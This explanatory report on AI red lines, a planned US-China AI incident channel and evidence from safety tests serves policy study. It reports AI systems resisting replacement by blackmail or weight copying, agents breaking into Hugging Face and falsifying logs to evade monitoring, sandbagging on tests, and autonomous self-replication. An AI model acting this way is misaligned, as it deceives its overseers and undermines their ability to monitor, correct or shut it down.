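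| 30 days | The company delivers its report on the cause | The authority decides whether tests may resume, corrects the register entry and revises the tripwire |

The register lets officials act on the second company within half an hour. Without it, they would depend on the first company to tell them who else has the model.

The notice to Beijing is the most delicate step. Chinese engineers need to know how the program got in, but if American hospitals have the same flaw, a full description would help an attacker. The American side could send the addresses first and describe the flaw once the software's maker has repaired it. Software can order a pause automatically, since a pause does little harm if the alarm turns out to be an engineer plugging in the wrong cable, but a person should check the facts before a message goes to a foreign government.

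Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A tripwire that relies on logs won't work if the model can edit them, so the monitoring has to run on machines the model cannot reach.

Under the laws of late 2026, Chinese officials could see an attack from American addresses days before anyone in Washington was able to explain it. In China, the hospital would have to report a serious enough cyber incident within four hours, or within one hour if it counts as critical infrastructure. In California, the company might have 15 days. The company might not have to report at all, because SB 53 covers loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The law also covers a model that deceives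 its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it exempts tests designed to provoke the deception.

### The US-China incident channel

The US and Chinese governments had been considering an emergency line for AI since 2023, when their leaders met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials came to the first talks in Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. In November 2024, however, the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities,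 alarmed both governments.

In September 2026, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the two official accounts side by side. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents". The sentences otherwise match closely, and both refer to AI in general, so the difference is probably branding.

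Neither the US nor China has defined an incident. The announcement also left open what information each government would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the line.

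Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Guangzhou case meets both tests. But an agent that enters a foreign database and damages nothing meets only Triolo's, and it could still look like espionage. His test therefore seems better for preventing misunderstandings, although it would produce many more notices. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

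Triolo also points out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington can only pass on warnings it has received. The Venice signers had put the steps in the same order, with national authorities first and international coordination built on them, but the governments have begun with international coordination.

A message has to be believable as well as prompt. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. Sharing logs would help, but logs can reveal what a model can do and how its developer monitors it. A government that expects its rival to exploit such details may send a notice too vague to be reassuring.

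On 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for promptly reporting serious incidents involving either country's models, but gave no start date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent later said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included this.

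### The London statement: from future risk to immediate threat

The scientists who met in London in April 2026 also asked for international cooperation, but they were mainly concerned with people deliberately using AI to carry out attacks. The signers in Oxford had written that AI "may soon" be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. The London text, which Tsinghua University published in English and Chinese, describes AI-enabled cyberattacks as "already upon us". Loss of control, a central concern of the earlier statements, appears only near the end, among the risks that should follow.

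The signers argue that AI lowers the skill malicious groups and individuals need for an attack and increases the damage they can do. Some frontier systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and they can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signers warn that far more people can now carry out attacks on hospitals, water supplies or electricity grids, which once required well-resourced groups. They expect some damage because preparation has lagged, but think urgent action can keep it from becoming society-wide.

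To counter cyberattacks, the signers recommend that governments protect critical infrastructure and learn to test frontier models themselves. Governments and developers should together set levels of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The signers want these thresholds backed by "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The thresholds are more concrete than anything in the Venice text. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair flaws, and developers would check the identity of people who want to use the most capable models. Governments and companies would share signs of attacks across borders, possibly with help from Interpol. Over the longer term, the signers want public money for replacing old systems, rewriting code in safer programming languages and proving mathematically that important software works as intended.

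Delay matters most for open-weight models because a developer cannot take back parameters that anyone can download. The Oxford signers had wanted governments to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous system, but in London they accepted that this is impossible once its parameters have been released.

The signers describe biological misuse as slower but potentially worse, since AI may help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. They report that within two years frontier systems went from well below PhD-level experts to above them in answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. In controlled studies, AI helped substantially with virology protocols compared with the internet alone. These studies are stronger evidence than the 2024 study of attack planning cited in the *Science* paper, which found that older models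 made no significant difference. The evidence still mostly concerns written work. For laboratory work, the signers claim only that by mid-2025 AI systems could help non-experts with some steps.

Many of the biological recommendations resemble those for cyberattacks, including restricted access, monitoring of use and national testing capacity. Authorities would also get early access to potentially dangerous models, under graded oversight similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories. For open-weight models, the signers propose removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They admit this only slows the spread of that knowledge, since someone who has the data can still train the model on it, so they also want governments to secure the most worrying pathogen data. They would require companies that make synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen orders,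 which would work even against an attacker whose AI model has no safeguards. They also want governments to invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions with weak biosecurity.

The signers write in the English version that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake. The Chinese version, which Tsinghua labels an official translation, has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives instead. This looks like a translation error. Neither version includes a calculation to support its figures.

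The forecast is that attackers with minimal capacity will gain some state-level hacking abilities by spring 2027. Two months after the London meeting, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a similar warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). According to Quartz (2026), the agencies expected the public to have offensive tools as strong as those of the leading models within twelve months. Quartz also reports that open-source releases have trailed the leading companies by about half a year. If that gap holds, keeping a closed model from the public gives defenders roughly six months to repair their systems.

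The agencies' agreement with the scientists makes the forecast somewhat more credible, but both may be relying on the same few demonstrations by AI companies. The London signers left "minimal capacity" and "certain state-level" abilities undefined, so people could disagree in 2027 about whether the forecast came true. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents can carry out a serious attack. But a leading company was running those agents, so the break-in is little evidence of what an amateur could do with a model available to the public.

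## The red lines and what each one forbids

Officials can use a register to learn which models exist, but not which ones are too dangerous to run. In Oxford, IDAIS (2023) proposed using red lines to decide this. If a system crossed one, its operator would have to terminate it immediately, "including all copies". Governments would jointly build and maintain the capacity for such shutdowns. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a line.

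The Oxford signers named no red lines. The Beijing signers named five but did not repeat the demand for termination. The table gives the core of each line in IDAIS's published wording.

| Red line | Core wording | What it forbids | Words open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability | "improve", "explicit human approval" |
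| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | An action | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | A contribution to human misuse | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability | "autonomously", "serious" |
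| Deception | "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it might cross the other lines | An ability | "consistently" |

### Abilities, actions and assistance

The test a regulator needs depends on what the red line forbids. To find out whether a model has an ability, testers switch off its safeguards, connect it to good tools and try many different instructions. One success shows that the model has the ability, even if it normally refuses to use it. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, because another team might succeed with better tools.

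If a red line forbids an action, the regulator needs to know how the system behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave. Researchers call this its propensity, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists propensity assessment alongside dangerous capability assessment. Propensity takes many trials to measure. If a system commits no violations in n independent trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a violation, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 violations a day for a service that handles a million tasks daily.

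Testers checking the red line on weapons have to study people as well as the model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest did this by comparing teams with and without a language model.

A ban on an ability also has to define the "system". A model behind filters, on a network with no outside connection, can't copy itself anywhere. If the filters and the network are part of the system, a developer can comply by adding safeguards, but anyone who steals the weights gets a model without them. If only the bare model counts, the developer must not train one that can copy itself. The Beijing signers didn't choose between these readings, but their aim of preventing the "development and deployment" of systems that breach the lines fits the stricter one better.

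Stuart Russell, who signed in Beijing, co-wrote the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) a year later with eight colleagues. It distinguishes unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which an AI system must avoid even while carrying out a legitimate request. For example, an agent must not spy through strangers' webcams to help its user. Governments can punish a bad use afterwards, as they do with other human conduct, but they may have to prevent a bad behaviour through design requirements. All five Beijing lines apply to AI systems. Even the line on weapons doesn't forbid a person to do anything, so a government would need other laws to punish the user.

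### Copying and self-improvement

The replication line covers both exact copies and the creation of new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". Without the second part, a system could avoid the ban by building a slightly different successor.

Suppose a company tells a coding agent to speed up the training of its next model. In one week the agent proposes 400 changes to the training code, and a single engineer has to approve them, which leaves six minutes per change in a 40-hour week. By Thursday the engineer is approving changes after reading only the agent's summaries. The agent ends up helping to create a model more capable than itself.

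The changes had explicit human approval if a manager's consent to the project is enough, but probably not if somebody has to understand and accept each one. The word "explicit" rules out counting silence as approval, but it doesn't rule out a click by someone who hasn't understood the change.

The words "and assistance" make the line stricter than a requirement for approval alone. If the agent writes all the code, starts the training run and checks the results, and a manager only signs off, the company has human approval but no human assistance. Read literally, the line forbids this, however careful the manager is. Companies would have to keep people involved in the work itself, which would cost more as the agents improve.

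The line forbids an ability, so a test should mainly check what the agent can do, rather than how diligent the engineer is. An agent with permission to alter the code and start a training run can improve a successor without approval, even if it never does. A regulator could test for this by instructing the agent to start a run without anyone's consent and seeing whether it succeeds. A company could pass this test by having two employees unlock each run with physical keys, but those employees might not know what they are approving.

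Copying is easier to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, calls self-replication a better candidate for a technical definition than power seeking because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Some cases are still awkward, such as when companies use software that starts extra copies of a model as demand rises. If an agent manages the servers and adds ten copies of itself under a rule an engineer wrote last year, it has only general approval. A regulator could accept such a rule if it capped the number of copies and listed the permitted servers. A similar limit for improvement is harder to write because developers often can't predict how capable a new model will be.

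The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, unless people can monitor it and halt it if necessary. Participants in an assembly that included Nobel laureates issued the declaration on 16 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. It would allow a fully automated process that somebody could watch and stop, which the Beijing wording forbids. The coding agent would fall outside the Rome text altogether, because a process with an engineer in it is not fully automated. The Rome text does have the advantage of placing the duty on organisations and governments, so it is clear who has to comply.

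### Power seeking

The power-seeking line forbids an AI system from "unduly" increasing its power and, unlike the line on replication, has no exception for human approval. If a fund gives a trading agent $10 million and tells it to double the money, and the agent succeeds, it controls twice as much capital as before. The fund's consent doesn't settle whether the agent crossed the line, because that depends on what counts as "unduly".

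"Unduly" could mean "beyond what the owner authorised". The agent would then comply with the red line until it borrowed more than its limit. But this reading would also permit an agent to corner a whole market if its owner authorised it. "Unduly" could also mean "more than the task requires", which would forbid an agent from renting a hundred servers for a job that needs two. This second reading works less well for money, because money is useful for almost any task.

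On a better reading, a gain would cross the line only if it made the system harder for people to correct or stop. Doubling the fund would then be harmless, but opening a bank account that the owner can't see would cross the line, even with only $100 in it. This reading fits the signers' worry about loss of control, but the statement doesn't commit them to it.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* also uses power seeking as its example of a term that is hard to define. Its borderline cases are a persuasive answer and an agent that gathers computing power for a user's harmless goal. It suggests that power seeking could be defined as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This replaces "unduly" with "substantially", and the trading agent would violate it, since an agent can do more with $20 million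 than with $10 million. The alternative it mentions, a list of special cases, is more promising because it could permit gains within a limit set by the owner and forbid hidden accounts outright.

The organisers' summary of the Beijing statement, on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, changes the meaning of this line. In the summary, the scientists want to prohibit the development of systems that "can" seek power. This bans the ability to seek power rather than the act, and leaves out "unduly". Read literally, the summary would prohibit most useful agents, because any agent that can spend money can acquire resources.

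### Help with weapons

A student asks a model how an influenza virus enters human cells, and the model gives the textbook answer. Few people would call this help with a weapon, although an attacker might need the same knowledge. In a harder case, a user with some laboratory training uploads fifty published papers. The model picks out the relevant methods, puts the steps in order and explains why the user's attempt last week failed. Every fact in its answers is public, but the model helps by selecting methods and correcting mistakes, so a regulator can't judge that help by checking the answers for secret information.

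In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and colleagues admit that such a line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An answer may teach a virology professor nothing and still be too advanced for a beginner to use. It may most help someone whose knowledge falls between theirs, so a test that recruits only experts or only beginners could miss the danger.

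What counts as "substantially" depends on how you measure the increase. Suppose 2 in 1,000 would-be attackers succeed without AI and 4 in 1,000 succeed with it. The model has doubled their chances, but only by adding 0.2 percentage points. A regulator who cares about the number of attacks would want both figures and an estimate of how many people will try.

The result also depends on the comparison. If testers compare each model with its predecessor, a series of small steps can go unnoticed. Five models in a row that each raise an attacker's chance of success by a fifth raise it about two and a half times in total:

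1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

Testers can avoid this by always comparing against the same baseline, such as the internet before chatbots. But a new model may then fail the test for giving help that anyone can already get from an older public model, and blocking the new model would not remove that help.

The sentence on weapons also mentions violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. These treaties bind states, so the signers presumably meant that AI should not help anyone do what the treaties prohibit. The conventions also cover production and stockpiling, which widens the line beyond design. For nuclear weapons, the line mentions only design, so an AI system that helped a group obtain nuclear material, but not design a bomb, might fall outside it.

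A developer could instead train its system to refuse any unauthorised user who asks for detailed help with biological weapons. Testers could check this much more easily, by sending requests and reading the replies. But a patient user could split a plan into twenty questions that each look harmless, and the system might answer them all. Refusal tests are useful for frequent checks, but they can't replace studies of what people achieve with the model.

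### Cyberattacks

The red line on cyberattacks applies to those that cause "serious" financial losses or "equivalent harm", but it gives no dollar figure. A regulator would have to decide how large a serious loss is and whether to add up small ones. If an AI system steals $50 from each of 100,000 people, each loss is small but the total is $5 million. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes an attack that forces a hospital to turn patients away.

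The line on cyberattacks covers only those a model carries out autonomously, so it doesn't apply when a human hacker chooses the target and directs each step while a model writes the code. The line on weapons doesn't apply either, unless the attack counts as a weapon of mass destruction. A model could therefore make a criminal gang ten times as productive without crossing any of the five lines. This is one of the larger gaps in the list, which the signers called non-exhaustive.

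The ban on ability seriously hinders defenders here, because they need much the same skills as attackers. A security company tests a bank's defences by trying to break in, with the bank's permission. If no AI system may be able to carry out a serious attack, the company can't use one for a realistic test. The scientists who met in London in 2026 proposed giving trusted defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills, but the Beijing line could forbid some of these models.

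Russell and colleagues list a simpler rule, that AI systems must not break into computers without authorisation. It permits the bank test and needs no estimate of financial loss. But it applies only once a system acts, and it applies equally to harmless and disastrous intrusions.

### Deception

The Beijing statement's deception line forbids any AI system that can make its designers or regulators misjudge whether it is likely, or able, to cross one of the other four lines. It doesn't forbid lying in general, so a chatbot can flatter its user, bluff in a game of poker or play a villain in a story without crossing it.

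The definition is this narrow because the other lines depend on tests. A model that deliberately does badly on a hacking test looks safe, and officials who trust the result may let it run. The phrase "likelihood or capability" covers both ways to mislead them. A model might hide what it can do, which would spoil a test of the cyberattack line, or it might behave well only when watched, which would spoil a test of the power-seeking line.

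The signers also avoided the question of what a machine intends. The line applies if the system causes a misunderstanding, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the system meant to cause it. But a poorly designed test can also mislead people, so investigators would need to show that the system's behaviour, not the test's design, produced the wrong result.

"Consistently" is vague, but it matters because repeated tests are much less likely to expose a model that hides a skill almost every time than one that sometimes shows it. Suppose a model hides a skill in each test run with probability q, and the runs are independent. The chance that it hides the skill in all ten runs is q¹⁰. This is about 35 per cent if q is 0.9, so testers will probably see the skill at least once, but about 90 per cent if q is 0.99. In practice the runs may not be independent, because a model that recognises one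 test may recognise them all, and more runs of the same test then add little.

This is the hardest of the five lines to test directly, because a model that crosses it successfully will appear not to have crossed it. Testers can instead build a model with a hidden skill and ask a separate team to find it, which measures how well the team's methods work. If the team fails, then finding nothing with the same methods in a real model is little evidence that nothing is hidden there.

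### From abilities to behaviour

According to Concordia AI's summary, the signers in Shanghai asked for commitments to "global verifiable behavioral red lines", a shift in emphasis from AI systems' capabilities to their behaviour. The organisers describe these lines as marking actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

A red line on what a system does is easier to check than one on what it can do, because a break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, whereas an outsider can't detect an unused ability without access to the model. A line on behaviour also doesn't outlaw a system for having skills with valuable legitimate uses.

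A purely behavioural red line takes effect only after a model has acted. Suppose a model can copy itself to servers its developer doesn't control, but has never tried. The Beijing wording already forbids this ability, whereas a behavioural line isn't crossed until the model acts, and that first violation could put it out of reach. Regulators could combine the two approaches by forbidding the action and treating the ability as an early warning that calls for stricter checks. For loss of control, this seems better than either rule alone because it doesn't depend on recovering a system that has already escaped.

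### Zeng Yi's alternative list

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Beijing statement but thought the list needed a theory behind it. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, call it "somewhat ad hoc", while acknowledging that it was a first step. They divide an AI catastrophe into three stages. Something triggers a failure, the system starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. Red lines should block dangerous triggers, let people react quickly to a failure, and slow the spread of harm. From this they derive four lines:

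- AI must not have the capability to bypass or mislead human oversight.
- AI must not help anyone carry out actions against large numbers of people without their consent, such as mass surveillance or manipulation.
- AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power grids and financial systems, unless human operators authorise it.
- AI must not independently research technologies that carry grave risks or have no clear benefit for humanity.

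The infrastructure rule handles the trading agent better than the word "unduly" does. The agent may trade within the financial system's rules, however much it earns, but may not change them. In the paper's example, an AI system may distribute electricity according to criteria that people have set.

The list is weaker on weapons. Zeng and colleagues match the Beijing red line on weapons to their ban on independent research. But the Beijing signers had in mind human misuse, such as a terrorist asking a model questions, and a model that answers them isn't doing independent research. The rule on actions against large numbers of people, which Zeng and colleagues present as their addition to the Beijing list, fits this case better.

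They also note that someone still has to define which decisions are "critical" enough to need human oversight, when a democratic vote counts as consent, and which technologies benefit humanity. They concede that an AI system could gain "undue mass influence" through social media while obeying every formal rule. The theory clarifies what each line is for, but words like "undue" still need interpretation.

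Comparing the red lines with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics is more useful for enforcement. Asimov's laws describe how a robot behaves when it works properly, whereas red lines have to hold when an AI system fails. Enforcement therefore requires barriers outside the model, such as limited permissions and separate monitoring, as well as training the model to respect the lines.

### Vague wording and enforcement

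Critics can reasonably object that nobody can enforce a ban on "unduly" increasing power, because a company can't tell in advance whether it complies and a good lawyer could defeat a regulator's accusation. Vague wording also makes a text easier to sign. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed in Beijing, reported "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). The participants might have agreed less if they had needed to put a number on "substantially". Senior figures from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance also signed, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* points out that the statement has no binding requirements, so neither company committed to a specific safety measure.

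Russell and colleagues say that an enforceable line should prohibit behaviour that is well defined, measurable and obviously unacceptable, and should apply everywhere and at all times. The replication line comes close to meeting these conditions where it covers copying. The line on weapons prohibits behaviour that is obviously unacceptable but not well defined and measurable. The line on cyberattacks would be hard to apply everywhere, since many governments want such abilities for their own armed forces. Three of the article's nine possible red lines, on replication, break-ins and weapons of mass destruction, match the Beijing list. Power seeking is not among the nine, perhaps because it is so hard to measure. Russell and colleagues stress that they don't necessarily want any of the nine in law.

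The best reply to the objection is in the Beijing statement itself, which does not claim to be a finished law. The signers asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines, meaning to make each one testable, before any system came close to crossing them. They also placed the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines.

One way to define a red line is to identify what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then settle the cases in between one by one. For power seeking, an agent could rent a server within its user's budget but couldn't move its own weights to a server its operator doesn't know about. An agent that spends leftover money on computing time for next week's work falls between these cases. A regulator might allow this if the agent reports the purchase and the user can cancel it. After enough such decisions, a company would know fairly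 well what was allowed.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has started on this work. In 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion. An accompanying report applies the red lines and indicators to 18 models. The framework separates replication from improvement, which makes sense because improvement is much harder to define. It has no separate heading for power seeking.

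This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can make the lines precise, but it is weaker on timing. The Beijing signers wanted the methods ready before any meaningful risk arose. Sixteen months later, the Shanghai signers already saw evidence of the danger, and governments had still not agreed on how to test for it.

The Beijing list also has gaps that more precise wording would not fill. It has no red line for lethal autonomous weapons or for AI control of critical infrastructure, while The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) has a separate heading for each.

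### Shutting down every copy

The Oxford penalty is easiest to carry out when a model runs only on machines belonging to its developer and a few known partners. The developer can then stop the service, cancel the partners' access and lock away the weights. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and colleagues suggest automated shutdown when monitoring systems detect a violation.

Even then, "rapid" and "safe" can conflict. If a hospital uses the model to schedule operations, an instant shutdown may harm patients, so the hospital needs to have a fallback ready. Deleting every copy would also destroy evidence investigators need. A sensible law would let them keep one copy, sealed and offline.

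The penalty becomes harsher when a regulator combines it with a ban on dangerous abilities. If testers find that a popular model can carry out a serious cyberattack, the model has crossed the Beijing line, even if it has harmed nobody. Under the Oxford rule, the developer would have to shut it down for all its customers. A company that faces this penalty has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities. Independent tests would reduce the problem, and so would a milder first step, such as a pause until the developer fixes the fault.

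The signers accepted in London that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it is no longer feasible to terminate all copies. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. If 100,000 people download it and governments delete 99.9 per cent of the copies, a hundred remain, and any of their owners can make more. The Oxford signers wanted to register open-source copies, which would help officials find the law-abiding owners but not the people most likely to misuse the model.

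Governments could still limit the damage by ordering websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. These orders would matter most for the largest models, which need more computing power than most individuals own. They would delay the harm but would not achieve the termination that the Oxford signers asked for. Red lines for open models are useful mainly before publication, which is one reason to take seriously the signers' demand for proof during training.

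The same problem explains why self-replication is on the Beijing list. Once a system has copied itself to unknown servers, its developer can't recall it, just as a developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights. According to *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, the campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines would forbid developing systems that people can't immediately terminate after losing control of them. Applied literally, that rule would prevent developers from publishing the weights of any model that could escape human control.

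## Whether AI systems have crossed the red lines

Under the Beijing wording, AI systems have crossed the red line on replication, very probably crossed the one on cyberattacks, and at least come close to the one on weapons. It is unclear whether they have crossed the lines on power seeking and deception, partly because the wording is vague and partly because a system that deceives its testers well will look harmless.

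### The evidence behind the Shanghai statement

In July 2025, the Shanghai signers claimed that some systems already "demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine human control. According to IDAIS, they supported this claim with several examples and case studies, which the organisers' summary doesn't name. At least two signers had professional ties to such research. Pan Xudong of Fudan University had co-written a study of self-replication, and Sam Bowman works at Anthropic, which publishes tests of its own models' behaviour.

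The best-known examples at the time came from staged tests. Three weeks before the meeting, Fortune China published a report by Thomas Urbain saying that Anthropic's Claude 4 had blackmailed an engineer when threatened with shutdown, and that OpenAI's o1 had tried to copy itself to outside servers and then denied it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, said o1 was the first large model in which his group had seen such behaviour.

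In a test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at an invented company, with access to emails about its coming replacement and an affair that the engineer responsible for it was having. The scenario left the model little choice except to blackmail him or accept its replacement. It blackmailed him in 84 per cent of runs in which the emails described the new model as more capable and sharing its values. In Apollo's tests, o1 tried to copy what it wrongly took to be its own weights in about 2 per cent of the runs where it learned that a new model would replace it.

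At the United Nations in September 2026, Bengio named three conditions for serious risk: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that lets the system act, according to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). In the staged tests, researchers supplied the environment, and in some of Apollo's tests they also gave the model a goal to pursue at all costs. These tests could show whether the model would act in such a situation, but not how often the situation arises in ordinary use.

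How often a model misbehaves in use depends heavily on that frequency. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day, and its model misbehaves in 84 per cent of situations like the one Anthropic staged. If such a situation comes up once in ten million tasks, the model misbehaves about once every twelve days. If it comes up once in ten thousand, the model misbehaves 84 times a day. When the signers met, nobody had measured how often such situations come up.

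Their sentence is therefore accurate if "demonstrate" means that some systems acted this way in experiments. It would be too strong as a claim about everyday use, since Urbain reported that the behaviour appeared only when researchers set up extreme scenarios. That finding became less reassuring a year later, when agents taking part in an exercise broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

### Eighteen models and no red line crossed

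Shanghai AI Laboratory presented its evaluation of 18 models the same week as the Shanghai meeting. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve in proportion to capability, an idea he calls the "45-degree law". In 2024 he proposed yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits, according to Concordia AI.

The laboratory sorted models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use with monitoring. Models in the yellow zone have passed an early-warning threshold, a capability level that suggests a red line may be near, and need stronger safeguards. Developers should suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone.

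None of the 18 models reached the red zone. No model passed even the early-warning threshold for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some that reason at length before answering were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

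Two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Shanghai statement. They could accept both documents without contradiction, because a system can try to undermine its developer's controls without being capable enough to pose an intolerable risk. The laboratory's result on self-replication is harder to reconcile with that of Pan, another signer.

### Copying

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported, seven months before the Shanghai meeting, that two AI systems could copy themselves. One ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan and operate a computer, told it to replicate itself, and left it to work alone. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama system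 succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine.

A single success shows that a system has the ability, though ten trials are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the test to 32 systems. Eleven succeeded, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

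The main objection is that the test was too easy. Anyone can download the weights of these models, and in the experiments the system already had access to the files. Copying them and starting a second program is routine work for a system administrator. A commercial model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer's protected servers, then find a machine to run on and a way to pay for it.

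The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined those harder steps separately. In April 2025 it published *RepliBench*, 20 families of tasks covering how a system might obtain weights, money and computing power and then keep itself running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten attempts per task, and in nine families on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights from poorly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up long-lasting copies. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, though they were improving quickly.

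The follow-up to the Fudan study criticises evaluations that test only parts of replication, and presents its own test as the first to cover the whole process. The criticism is fair, because a model that passes each part separately may still fail to combine them. But the complete task in the Fudan experiments was much easier than the one the British institute had split into parts. Copying files within reach doesn't show that a system could survive on the internet while people try to remove it.

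The Beijing line forbids a system "able to copy" itself without human approval and assistance, and doesn't mention survival, money or theft. The researchers' instruction was a kind of approval, but the systems needed no help to carry it out, and nothing suggests that the ability depended on who gave the instruction. On this wording, the systems crossed the line. Meta had released its model in July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting.

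This reflects the wording of the red line more than the danger. Pan and colleagues warn that such systems might form "an AI species" and collude against people, which goes far beyond what they observed. The Oxford penalty would require governments to terminate every copy of a model that people have freely downloaded, although the model's ability to copy itself adds little to what they can already do. A line that also required the system to reach machines its operator doesn't control would fit the signers' worry better. The evidence from 2025 suggests that AI systems are close to that line but have not crossed it.

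### Self-improvement

The same line forbids systems that can improve themselves without human approval and assistance. Google DeepMind published an early measurement of AI self-improvement in May 2025. Its coding agent AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to write programs and then tests and refines them, made one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. Gemini had helped to improve its own training, but people chose the problem, wrote the test for judging answers and decided to use the result. Because they gave both approval and assistance, AlphaEvolve's work did not cross the line.

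Agents have since become better at the necessary work, if the London signers' claims about coding are right. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who had briefed the country's top leaders on AI, warned in July 2025 that progress would speed up once AI directs its own training and could then exceed what people can predict or control.

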